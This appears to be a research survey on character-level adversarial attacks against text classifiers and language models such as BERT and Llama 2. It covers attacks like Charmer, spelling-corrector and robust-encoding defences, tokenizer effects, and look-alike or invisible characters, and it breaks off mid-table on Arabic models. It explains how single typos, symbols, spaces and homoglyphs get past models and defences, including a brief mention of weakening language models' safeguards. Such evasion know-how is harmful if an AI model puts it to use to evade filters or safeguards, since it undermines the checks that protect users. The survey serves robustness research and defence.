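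Trying every possible edit at all 67 positions would have taken 3,752 queries. The saving is much larger for long texts, because only the first test needs more queries as the text grows. The longest news item in the experiments has 844 characters, and the alphabet for that dataset has 82. A round takes 1,689 + 20 × 83 = 3,349 queries, compared with 140,187 for the full search.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 positions after trying values from 1 to 70 on SST-2 with a single edit. The success rate kept rising with more positions, but only slightly beyond 20. Positions chosen by the space test worked much better than the same number of random positions.

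Charmer also repeats the test after every edit, so it accounts for how earlier edits change the effect of later ones. But its search is still greedy, so it can miss pairs of edits that work only together.

### Results on BERT and Llama 2

The main comparison used a separately trained BERT model for each task. The table gives the success rate and, after the slash, the average edit distance. On MNLI, a natural language inference task, the attacks changed only the second of the two sentences. TextFooler replaces whole words, so its edit distances are larger.

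| Attack | SST-2 | AG-News | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100% / 1.47 | 98.51% / 3.68 | 100% / 1.14 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% / 3.74 | 60.51% / 11.75 | 84.88% / 2.30 |
| TextBugger | 68.49% / 5.97 | 50.85% / 19.79 | 85.36% / 4.17 |
| TextFooler | 95.16% / 17.17 | 78.98% / 53.18 | 92.26% / 9.83 |

The published percentages appear to be out of the sentences that the model classified correctly before the attack. BERT classified 806 of the 872 SST-2 sentences correctly (92.43%), and the published SST-2 percentages correspond to whole numbers of sentences out of 806. The edit distances seem to cover only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on difficult texts gets a misleadingly low average. Charmer's lead in edit distance is therefore probably larger than the table suggests.

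Charmer's lead in success rate may be partly due to looser rules. TextAttack's version of TextBugger cannot change a word twice or change very common words, and it must keep an automatic similarity score high. In this comparison, Charmer was limited to 10 edits, or 20 for AG-News, but had none of these rules. Charmer also uses far more queries. An average SST-2 sentence has about 214 positions, so one round takes about 1,330 queries and an average attack about 2,000, while DeepWordBug needs roughly one query per word.

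Charmer took only 1.27 seconds per sentence on SST-2 and 8.74 on AG-News, because the attacker had a copy of the model on a fast graphics processor and could test many edited versions at once. An older attack that tries characters at every position took 49 seconds per item on AG-News. A faster version of Charmer, which keeps only the best position, still succeeded on every SST-2 sentence, with an average of 1.74 edits in 0.34 seconds.

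Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the faster version on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small language model that they prompted to classify sentences from SST-2. To save more time, they first masked each token to find the ten most important ones, then tested only 40 positions within those. The attack succeeded on 95.47% of the sentences with an average of 2.55 edits, compared with 50.82% and 5.24 edits for DeepWordBug. Because the model is from 2023, these figures are not an estimate for current models. The method also uses the probabilities of the next token, which a chat service may not reveal.

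Charmer's most common edits mostly insert punctuation marks or symbols, as in "for$ce" for "force". Readers can easily see these edits and can usually still recognize the word. But Charmer also allows edits that turn one known word into another, and some of these change the meaning. In an MNLI example, "not able to be searched" became "Got able to be searched". This removes the one word that determines whether the two sentences in the example agree, so the model's new answer may be correct.

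The evidence that the edits preserve meaning is an automatic score that compares vectors for the original and edited sentences. On SST-2, Charmer averaged 0.90 out of 1, above DeepWordBug (0.80) and TextFooler (0.82) but slightly below TextBugger (0.91). Abad Rocamora and colleagues advise against using perplexity for this purpose because it can rise much more when a letter is repeated than when the meaning is reversed. A language model gave "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045.

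### How often one edit is enough

With a single edit, Charmer misled the ordinary BERT classifier on 516 of the 806 SST-2 sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly (64.02%). This result comes from a separate experiment on training models with attacked text, in which Charmer could make only one edit. The share of sentences vulnerable to a single edit is at least that high, because Charmer searched only 20 positions per sentence and may have missed some edits that would have worked.

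The result is consistent with the main comparison. If 64% of the sentences need one edit and the overall average is 1.47, the other 36% need an average of about 2.3 edits.

Successful attacks on MNLI made an average of 1.14 edits. Each made at least one, and every sentence that needed more added at least one extra edit to the total. At most about 14% of the sentences therefore needed more than one edit, and one was enough for at least 85%. Some of those edits, like the lost "not", changed the meaning, so the share of genuine errors must be somewhat lower.

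"One edit" can mean an insertion, a deletion, or a substitution. An attacker who can only replace letters has about half as many positions to choose from and would presumably succeed less often.

These figures also describe a model that reads tokens. The closest evidence for a character-level classifier comes from Gil and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments. Their most accurate search needed 1.66 substitutions on average after they excluded comments full of repeated profanities. By the same reasoning, one substitution must have been enough for at least a third of the remaining comments. Neither result shows that one letter is generally enough, because the share of texts for which it is enough depends on the task, and all three of these tasks involve short texts or texts in which a few words decide the answer.

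### What longer texts change

A longer text gives the attacker more places to edit, but it usually also gives the model more evidence for the correct class. The second effect seems to be stronger. Charmer needed an average of 1.14 edits on MNLI, 1.47 on SST-2 and 3.68 on AG-News. On MNLI it changed only one sentence, which was often short. However, the tasks differ in more than length. The class of a film review sentence may depend on one adjective, while a news item can mention a company, a product and a share price that all indicate the same topic.

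Some items also need far more edits than the average. In one item about a private spaceflight competition, Charmer made more than a dozen edits, which turned "Human Spaceflight" into "YuQan SpaceFlight" and damaged several other words. This attack counts as a success, just as an attack that inserts a single letter does.

Charmer's edits to the news items tend to fall near the beginning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because most items start with the headline, and the model may rely heavily on it. If so, a text's length matters less than how the evidence for its label is spread through it, and a long document with an informative title could be as easy to attack as a short one.

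HotFlip needed about eight edits in a 200-character news item, more than twice Charmer's average. But HotFlip attacked a different network under stricter rules, so this difference does not show that queries find better edits than gradients.

### Attacks with few queries or none

An attacker who must pay for each query, or who gets blocked after a few hundred, cannot run Charmer directly on the target model. The attacker can instead find the edits on a similar model and send only the finished text to the target, but Charmer's edits transfer poorly. Of the edited MNLI texts that misled BERT, 55.48% also misled the related model RoBERTa, and this was the highest transfer rate measured. On AG-News, the rate never exceeded 9.77%.

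DeepWordBug's texts transferred much better between LSTMs, whose accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%, probably because 30 misspellings turn important words into placeholders for any word-level model. Charmer stops at the first edit that changes the prediction of the model it queries, and that edit may not change another model's prediction. An attacker who cannot query the target would therefore probably do better to make more edits than the minimum, although this makes the text somewhat harder to read.

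A brief search found no character-level query attack from 2025 or 2026 that improves on Charmer, but it may have missed one. Two attacks instead address the number of queries needed. *SEP-Attack* (2026) relies on transfer, on the grounds that query attacks still need more queries than real services easily allow. *LBA* (2026) works with few queries and uses only the predicted class. On short film reviews and long Yelp reviews, it produced better attacks than earlier label-only methods at every query budget, and its results kept improving as the budget grew.

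## Spelling correctors as targets and as defences

People can correct a readable typo, so an obvious defence is to run a spelling corrector on the text before it reaches the model. But the best correctors are themselves neural networks that take letters as input, and an attacker can look for typos that they correct wrongly.

### How a semi-character network reads a word

People can often read words whose inner letters are jumbled. Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, built a corrector around this observation. It represents each word as a vector with three parts:

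$$x = \begin{bmatrix} b \\ i \\ e \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $b$ is the one-hot vector of the first letter, and $e$ is that of the last. The middle part, $i$, counts how often each character occurs between them. For "University", $b$ has a 1 at "U", $e$ has a 1 at "y", and $i$ has a 2 at "i" and a 1 at each of e, n, r, s, t and v. An LSTM takes one such vector per word, and a softmax over 10,000 known words gives the correction. Sakaguchi and colleagues added artificial typos to correct sentences and trained the network to predict the original words.

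The vector does not record the order of the inner letters. "Form" and "from" both start with "f", end with "m" and have one "o" and one "r" in between, so their vectors are identical and the network can distinguish them only by the surrounding words. It usually chooses correctly, but its errors include confusing "form" with "from", "trail" with "trial" and "there" with "three".

An attacker gains nothing by changing "problem" to "porblem", because the network's input stays the same. Replacing an inner letter does change the input, because it lowers one letter's count and raises another's.

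Replacing the first or last letter also changes only two entries but does more damage, probably because the artificial typos used in training never touched the outer letters. The network could therefore learn to treat those letters as always correct. It changed "rscheearch", a garbled "researcher", to "research", and Sakaguchi and colleagues suggest that the final "h" caused the error.

The table gives the share of misspelt words that each of three correctors restored. Enchant is a conventional spelling checker, and the convolutional network has the same basic design as the model that HotFlip attacks.

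| Corrector | Inner letters jumbled | One inner letter deleted | One inner letter inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-character network | 98.96% | 85.74% | 96.70% |
| Enchant | 57.15% | 37.01% | 88.54% |
| Character-level convolutional network | 17.17% | 21.30% | 35.00% |

The convolutional network turned "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" into "Cambridge Minority". Its poor results may be due in large part to its small training set of about 40,000 sentences. For *NeuSpell*, a collection of ten correctors, Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020) trained the convolutional and semi-character networks on 1.6 million sentences and tested them on misspellings by learners of English. The convolutional network corrected 75.8% of these misspellings and the semi-character network 76.7%.

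### How one letter defeats a corrector

A single edit can cause a wrong correction in several ways:

- The typo is itself a word. Deleting the "l" from "place" gives "pace", and "at the right pace" is good English, so the corrector has little reason to change it.
- The corrector chooses the wrong word. In a film review, it changed "antounding", a misspelling of "astounding", to "annoying", which reverses the reviewer's opinion.
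- The corrector marks the word as unknown. It can only output words from its vocabulary, so it cannot restore a rare word even if the typo is trivial.
- The corrector alters a correct word. In the sentence with "antounding", it also replaced the correctly spelled "austere" with "a", presumably because it did not know the word.

The two film review examples come from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who chose the edits to mislead a classifier behind the corrector.

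Some typos have no single right correction without context. Jayanthi and colleagues collected 322 sentences that each contain one of these typos, such as "whitch" for "witch" or "which", and "begger" for "bigger" or "beggar". They estimate that without using context, a corrector can fix at most half of them. The semi-character network fixed 65.9% of the typos, a corrector based on BERT fixed 72.1%, and the commercial service Grammarly, tested in July 2020, fixed 71.4%.

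None of these percentages measures resistance to an attacker, who needs only one insertion that the corrector fails to fix. A corrector that fixes 97% of random insertions may still fail on one possible insertion in most words.

### A corrector in front of a classifier

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a semi-character corrector in front of a BERT model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could swap two neighbouring inner letters, delete or insert an inner letter, or replace one with the letter on a neighbouring key. The attacker could not change very common words or words of fewer than four letters.

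For attacks with one edit, Pruthi and colleagues tried every allowed edit until one changed the prediction. Accuracy under attack therefore counts only the sentences that BERT classified correctly whichever edit the attacker chose. Without a corrector, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one edit and to 24.6% with two. The edits rarely changed the meaning. In a human check of 50 attacked reviews that the model got wrong, 48 still expressed the original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

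The corrector's vocabulary had 10,000 words, so Pruthi and colleagues had to decide what BERT should receive in place of a word that the corrector marked as unknown. They tested three options:

- BERT receives the word as the attacker wrote it.
- A second corrector, with a vocabulary of 78,470 words from a larger collection of film reviews, tries to recognize the word.
- BERT receives the neutral word "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.

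The table compares these options with no corrector and with After the Deadline, an open-source spelling checker. "Word errors" is the share of words the corrector got wrong when most words contained a random typo.

| Corrector | Accuracy, no edit | One edit | Two edits | Word errors | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | – | – |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 11.2% | not reported |
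| Semi-character, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 30.3% |
| Semi-character, second corrector | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| Semi-character, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.6% | 11.3% |

With the neutral word, accuracy was 88.3% both before any attack and after one or two swaps of inner letters, as expected from the network's design. Insertions reduced accuracy the most, to 78.0% with one edit.

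### Why fewer word errors can mean less protection

The second corrector made the fewest word errors, but the neutral word protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. If the $n$ misspellings of one word that a type of edit allows reach the classifier as $u$ different inputs, the sensitivity for that sentence is

$$\frac{u}{n}$$

The table gives the mean of this fraction over the sentences for the four types of edit. A lower value means the attacker has fewer choices. The value can't reach zero, because even a perfect corrector produces one output.

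A spelling corrector with a lower error rate can be a weaker defence, because the error rate averages over typos while an attacker looks for the worst one. Suppose a word has 100 possible typos. One corrector restores the word from 90 of them and turns the other ten into ten different wrong words, so its error rate is 10%. An attacker can choose among those ten words, and one of them may change the sentiment of the sentence, as "annoying" could. Another corrector marks all 100 typos as unknown and always outputs "a", so its error rate is 100%. The attacker can then only erase the word, which does no harm if the rest of the sentence makes the sentiment clear.

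The best evidence for this explanation is that replacing unknown words with "a", rather than leaving them unchanged, barely changes the error rate but lowers sensitivity from 30.3% to 11.3% and raises accuracy after one edit from 68.0% to 75.0%. For a classifier that reads whole words, the more accurate second corrector raised accuracy after one edit only from 58.6% to 59.6%, while replacing unknown words with "a" raised it to 63.2%. These results cover only a few variants of one corrector, so they show that sensitivity matters but not how much it matters in general.

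Replacing unknown words with a neutral word can also lower accuracy. In a test on 200 pairs of sentences, BERT had to decide whether both sentences meant the same thing, which often depends on names. Replacing unknown words with "a" lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the corrector removed some correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged kept this accuracy at 89.0%. After one edit, accuracy was 84.5% when unknown words were left unchanged and 82.5% when they were replaced with the neutral word.

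### Correctors that use more context

A corrector that makes better use of the sentence's context should make fewer mistakes with words like "whitch". Jayanthi and colleagues added ELMo, a pretrained network that represents each word in its context, to the semi-character network. This raised the share of learners' misspellings it corrected from 76.7% to 79.8%.

They then repeated the film review attacks with this corrector in front of three classifiers other than BERT. They report that it beat the earlier corrector in most cases, but the gains were often small. After one edit of any type, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 64.0% for the word-level classifier and fell from 51.6% to 51.5% for the character-level one. After two edits, the word-level classifier showed a larger gain, from 52.4% to 58.0%.

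This comparison used only the version of the earlier corrector that leaves unknown words unchanged. The version that replaces them with a neutral word had brought the character-level classifier to 55.2% after one edit and 48.4% after two, compared with 51.5% and 41.0% for the ELMo corrector. Changing how unknown words were handled helped this classifier more than making better use of context did.

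More recent research uses larger pretrained language models as correctors, and *LMSpell* (2025) studies this approach. Such a model should distinguish "form" from "from" more reliably than a small LSTM. The results above all come from much smaller correctors, so they provide little evidence of how it would handle typos chosen to mislead it. A larger model is not guaranteed to resist them, because letter edits also misled Llama 2 when it classified text.

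### Robust encodings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaces each word with a code rather than trying to recover the correct word. A word shares its code with its likely typos and with other words it could be confused with after an attack. The classifier receives only these codes, so a typo that leaves the code unchanged cannot affect its output.

To build the codes, they take 100,000 common English words and link any two that an attacker could turn into the same string with one edit each. "Bleak" and "break", for example, can both become "bxeak". The simplest scheme gives all words connected by a chain of links the same code. No typo can then move a word from one code to another, but the chains can join words that have little in common. "At" and "about" share no typo, but both share one with "abet", so all three get the same code.

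A better scheme balances two goals. Stability is high if the typos of a word, especially a frequent one, lead to few different codes. Fidelity is high if frequent words keep codes of their own, so that the classifier can still distinguish them. Jones and colleagues start with a separate code for every word and keep merging the groups whose merger most increases

$$\gamma \cdot \text{fidelity} + (1 - \gamma) \cdot \text{stability}$$

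until no merger helps. They set $\gamma$ to 0.3. A misspelt string gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, and a string that is not a typo of any known word gets a placeholder.

Each code is the most frequent word in its group, so encoded text looks strange. In one film review, "a major career" becomes "a mother center". Jones and colleagues reduce the effect of these substitutions by training BERT on encoded text, where it can learn what "mother" usually stands for.

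In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could make one edit to every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under this rule. But for 66% of the film review sentences, every version produced the same encoded text, and most of the other sentences had only a few possible encodings. Jones and colleagues could therefore run BERT on every possible encoding and calculate exactly how many sentences had a classification that no allowed attack could change.

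The table gives the average accuracy over six classification tasks.

| System | Unaltered text | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with Pruthi's corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The 71.3% figure accounts for every allowed attack. The other two systems were tested with only a limited search for attacks, so their accuracy against the worst allowed edits is probably even lower than measured.

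The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered text by 10.1 percentage points, and the loss is larger on tasks where exact wording matters. On MNLI, accuracy without an attack fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. On RTE, a smaller inference task with two possible answers, accuracy under attack was 49.8%, about the same as guessing.

Jones and colleagues also built codes for an attacker who can only reorder inner letters. These codes group words that have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, which is the information the semi-character network uses. Accuracy was 81.4% both with and without the attack.

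### Charmer against both defences

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the corrector and the encodings with their query attack, Charmer. They first made Charmer follow rules based on the earlier experiments. It had to keep the first and last letters of each word, use only lowercase English letters, not edit words shorter than four characters, and not edit any word more than once. They then dropped each rule separately while keeping the others.

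The table gives the success rate on film review sentences that the defended model had classified correctly. There were about 772 such sentences for the corrector and 732 for the encodings.

| Rules for the attacker | Corrector | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Short words allowed | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Repeated edits to a word allowed | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Last letter free | 93.91% | 71.72% |
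| First letter free | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Other characters allowed | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| No rules | 100% | 100% |

When Charmer followed all the rules, it misled the model with robust encodings on only seven sentences. The rules alone do not explain this low number, because Charmer also followed them against BERT without a defence and still succeeded on 96.65% of sentences.

The corrector did much worse here than in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, where one edit changed the answer on about 15% of the sentences that the defended model classified correctly. Charmer could make up to ten edits and was not limited to neighbouring keys. Without any rules, it needed an average of 1.28 edits to mislead BERT behind the corrector, fewer than the 1.47 it needed against BERT alone. The corrector evidently turned some typos that BERT would have tolerated into words that misled it. For instance, without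 the rule on short words, changing "to" to "td" led the corrector to write "bad".

The encodings fail on other characters because their list of typos includes only lowercase letters. A string such as "for$ce" is not on the list, so it gets the placeholder, which in effect deletes the word. This gap looks easy to close because two words that can both become a string containing "$" can usually also both become the same string with "x" in place of "$", so the encodings already group them together.

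Spaces within words are harder to defend against. The encodings process the two parts of "asto nding" separately and produce "also nothing". The corrector also treats the parts as separate words, and changed "ch rming" to "cold running". A defence would have to check whether neighbouring strings belong together.

Allowing changes to the first letter would also make the encodings less informative. "Bad", "sad", "mad" and "had" could all become "xad", so the simplest scheme would give them the same code. Many short words would end up in a few large groups, and the classifier could no longer distinguish words in the same group.

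### Do the rules protect the meaning or the defence?

Pruthi and colleagues and Jones and colleagues cite research on reading, including Rawlinson's thesis, to justify keeping the first and last letters fixed. Both groups want to exclude edits that people could not understand. Abad Rocamora and colleagues object that these rules protect the meaning of every word, when a classifier's correct answer depends on the whole text. A reader who cannot decipher one word may still know that a review is positive. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also point out that attackers insert and delete spaces in practice.

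Reading research only partly supports the rule on outer letters. Changes at the beginning of a word slow readers most, but participants in Warrington and colleagues' experiment still understood sentences in which those letters were swapped. The rule therefore excludes many readable edits as well as unreadable ones. The rule on short words is better justified, because changing one letter can remove a word such as "not" and reverse the meaning. That rule also made little difference to Charmer's results.

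The restriction to lowercase letters is the hardest to justify as a way to preserve meaning, and here Abad Rocamora and colleagues have the stronger case. Most people can easily read "for$ce" and "ch rming", yet dropping this rule alone raised the attack success rate against the encodings from 0.96% to 98.09%.

Their 100% is also an imperfect measure of failure, because some of Charmer's edits change the correct answer. Jones and colleagues' guarantee is exact for the typos on their list. A proof of this kind needs some list, but a spammer can use a typo that is not on it.

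## What letter edits do to models that read tokens

The Charmer attack needed between one and three character edits on average to mislead BERT and Llama 2 on film review sentences, even though both models read tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens beforehand.

### How one letter changes the tokens

Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes. It repeatedly adds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists about 33,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 256,000 for Gemma 2, two open language models. A frequent word usually becomes a single token, while a rare string stays in several pieces.

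BERT's tokenizer takes the longest token in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the remaining letters. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "inspire" misspelt as "inspird", which the tokenizer splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd". The longest token that matches the start of the misspelt word is "ins", and the remaining letters form pieces that have nothing to do with inspiration.

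A character-level model receives seven one-hot vectors for "inspire", and the typo changes only the last one. BERT receives different embeddings for the whole word, and if the number of pieces changes, every later token also moves to a new position. The three new embeddings don't indicate that the word is one letter away from "inspire", so BERT can connect the two only if it has learned to do so from similar strings in its training text.

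Some typos disrupt a word's tokens less than others. "Robustness" is split into "robust" and "ness", and an extra "s" at the end only adds a third token. Sun and colleagues found that insertions harmed BERT least and wrong keys most, which they attribute to this difference in how much typos disrupt the tokens.

### One typo in BERT

Sun and colleagues used gradients to find the most important word in a film review sentence, then tried likely typing errors in it. One typo in that word lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while a typo in the least important word lowered it only to 91.7%.

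When the word was chosen at random, accuracy was 86.1%, but this figure probably overstates the harm of a random typo. According to the published algorithm, the program still tried several typos of the chosen word and stopped when one changed the classification. After ten typos in random words, accuracy was 39.3%. A result that far below the 50% expected from guessing would be strange without such a search.

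Answering questions about a passage was even harder. One typo in the question's most important word reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 23.6%, and a typo in the least important word reduced it to 41.8%.

Sun and colleagues also measured how often people notice such typos. Ten people looked at each sentence for three seconds. On average, they spotted the typo in about 16 sentences, apparently out of 100, when it was in the most important word, and in 20 when it was in a random word. The time limit lowers these figures, but they suggest that someone skimming a text would miss most single typos.

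### Random typos in current language models

Zhu and colleagues changed one random letter in 10% of the words of each text. They either replaced the letter with one on a neighbouring key or swapped it with the letter beside it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for unaltered text, wrong keys and swaps. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that take several steps.

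| Model | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 84.7 / 73.1 / 75.8 | 39.7 / 27.6 / 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4 / 72.3 / 75.2 | 69.8 / 51.8 / 42.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.5 / 80.9 / 82.6 | 80.4 / 72.9 / 58.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.8 / 80.3 / 81.2 | 84.5 / 70.6 / 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90 / 82 / 85 | 85 / 81 / 67 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 88 / 77 / 87 | 97 / 93 / 82 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 89 / 70 / 86 | 96 / 87 / 73 |

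Letter swaps lowered scores by 1 to 9 percentage points on BoolQ and by 15 to 28 on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable task. With wrong-key edits, however, scores for the three OpenAI configurations fell more on BoolQ than on GSM8K.

Altered numbers probably explain much of the damage from swaps. A swap that turns "48" into "84" changes the problem, and a model that solves the new problem correctly gets no credit. Among problems that the four open models had solved before the swaps, Zhu and colleagues found that the models got 77% wrong when a swap hit a numeral and 33% wrong when it did not. The 33% is the better measure of a real fault in the models, and it is still high.

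Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided this problem by leaving numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or as words. They tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families in up to 12 languages, with typos modelled on real typing. On mathematics problems, the average accuracy of the Qwen3 models fell from about 40% to about 27% when there were 70 typos per 100 words. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, swaps in only 30% of the words reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy from 84.5% to 16.3%. The models and languages differ, but the contrast suggests that changed numbers caused a large part of the fall in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

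Zhao and colleagues found mathematics more sensitive to typos than simple classification. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen3 models judged whether one sentence follows from another about as well as they did without typos, but their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a passage fell from just over 50% to about 45%.

Larger models in the same family usually lose less. Zhao and colleagues found a relative loss of 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. Swaps on GSM8K lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 28 points and that of the related Llama 3.3 70B by 13 points. Across families, *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear correlation between size and robustness in the small open models it tested. Typos consistently lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

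Zhu and colleagues also argue that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile. Wrong-key typos lowered its score by an average of 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without, across four tasks. Each task had only 100 questions for the OpenAI models, so the difference may be partly chance. Still, the result shows that a model does not automatically recover from typos when it has more time to work on the text. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the newest models, and a literature search found no comparable measurements for its successors.

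### Chosen typos in language models

All these results are for random typos, but an attacker would choose more damaging ones. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tried typos in the important words of a question and kept the one most likely to cause an error. One edit lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight edits lowered it to 19.2%.

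A single chosen typo thus made this model lose about one in nine of its correct answers. In earlier tests on film reviews, one typo chosen by exhaustive search made BERT lose about half of its correct answers. A mathematics problem may be harder to spoil with one misspelt word, but Gan and colleagues also searched fewer typos, so a better attack might do more damage.

Zhu and colleagues' random swaps lowered a Mistral-7B-Instruct model's score to 20.1%, almost as low as Gan and colleagues' eight chosen edits did. Random edits should do less damage than chosen ones, and altered numerals are again a likely reason for the low score. The search found no test of chosen typos on a large language model from 2025 or 2026, so nobody appears to have published how current models respond to the most damaging typo that people can still read.

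### Whether the splitting causes the errors

Typos increase the number of tokens in a text, but the extra length alone does little harm. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened texts with fillers such as "um" and "you know", accuracy barely changed. They argue that the errors come from the unusual tokens that typos create.

The pieces of an edited word have the wrong embeddings and also receive too much attention. Attention is the step in which a transformer calculates how much each token should contribute to the representation of the others. In one GSM8K problem, typing errors increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63. The damaged pieces received 67% of the attention, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

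To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues ran four models on misspelt problems and replaced the attention pattern, the embeddings, or both with those from the correct text. Correct attention alone made three of the models significantly worse, because it directed them to the wrong embeddings. Correct embeddings alone clearly helped only one model. Replacing both recovered 45–71% of the lost accuracy in three models, but the fourth, Qwen3.5, showed no clear recovery. Each test used only 100 problems.

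Other results show that splitting is not the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues imitated the errors of text-scanning software in 20% of the words. This split words about three times as much as swaps in 10% of them, but Llama 3.3 70B solved 93% of GSM8K problems with scanning errors and only 79% with swaps, compared with 95% of the originals. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce more familiar pieces. Swapped digits could also explain part of the gap.

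Swaps also affected Llama 3.1 8B very differently in two of their experiments. In the main one, swaps in 10% of the words lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a smaller one at the same rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%. These results are hard to reconcile unless the smaller experiment left the numerals unchanged.

Where a typo falls matters as much as how the tokenizer splits the word. In problems with an added irrelevant sentence, swaps in that sentence lowered scores by 2.5 points, compared with 21.0 points for swaps in the part needed for the solution.

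Correcting the text first helped in only some tests. A spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B had lost to wrong keys on BoolQ, but made the results worse after swaps. When the model had to correct the text itself before answering, its BoolQ accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Using Llama 3.3 70B as the corrector restored the accuracy lost to wrong keys on BoolQ but recovered none in the other three tests.

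### Token growth and lost answers

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) compare the damage from many kinds of character edits with the growth in token count. They tested Laya, a model based on ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT, on 566 multiple-choice items that a language model had written. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability instead of generating text.

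The version of Laya in the table answered 87.1% of the unaltered items correctly. The percentages are shares of those correct answers.

| Edit | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Invisible space after every character | 72% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Invisible space after 30% of characters | 36.5% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 30% of letters | 19.7% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |

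Across 16 kinds of edit, the rank correlation between token growth and lost answers was 0.96, so edits that added more tokens almost always did more damage. But most of these edits change far more than one letter. Even a 10% edit rate changes about 20 letters in a 200-letter message, so the result is weak evidence about single-edit attacks.

More edits also produce more tokens and more damage of other kinds, so the two would be correlated even if the splitting itself were harmless. But the number of edits cannot be the only cause, because at the same nominal rate of 30%, losses ranged from 11.8% for Greek look-alikes to 54% for one type of invisible character. Truncation may also contribute, since Laya reads at most 512 tokens and an altered text that grows several times longer may lose its end.

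### Look-alike characters

Computers store each character as a number. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same to a reader, but they are numbers 97 and 1072 in the Unicode standard.

Replacing a letter with a look-alike, such as a Cyrillic letter in an English word, is the closest that text comes to an invisible change in an image. An image attack changes the pixels slightly, while a look-alike may not change them at all. For the model, however, the change is as large as any other substitution. A character-level model receives a different one-hot vector, or no valid one if its alphabet lacks Cyrillic letters. English words with a Cyrillic letter in the middle are rare in the text used to build a tokenizer, so the tokenizer usually has to split them into small pieces.

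Khan and P trace research on such edits to Eger and colleagues and to Boucher and colleagues. In 2019, Eger and colleagues found that visually similar characters disrupt language software far more than they disrupt people. In 2021, Boucher and colleagues used changes that readers cannot see. Khan and P also cite work showing that hidden changes to a text can weaken language models' safeguards.

Look-alikes are easier to undo than ordinary typos, because a program can replace a Cyrillic letter inside an otherwise Latin word without understanding the sentence. Khan and P wrote a program that converts look-alikes to Latin letters and removes invisible characters. Across 12 kinds of disguised or invisible characters, it reduced the average loss from 34.9% to 1.5% and left accuracy on unaltered text unchanged. They wrote it knowing which edits they would test. A narrower program, based on a different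 set of attacks, reduced the loss only to 23.7%. Neither program could repair "inspird", because it contains only ordinary letters.

### Marks and letters in Arabic

In Arabic, an attacker can also add diacritics, the small marks above or below letters that show short vowels. Writers usually leave them out, and readers infer the vowels from context. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested five models related to BERT on classifying tweets as positive or negative. They inserted diacritics into the tweets, replaced letters with similar ones, and changed spellings to imitate dialect differences. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

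| Model | Unaltered | Diacritics | Similar letters | Dialect spellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94 | 2 | 0 | 91 |
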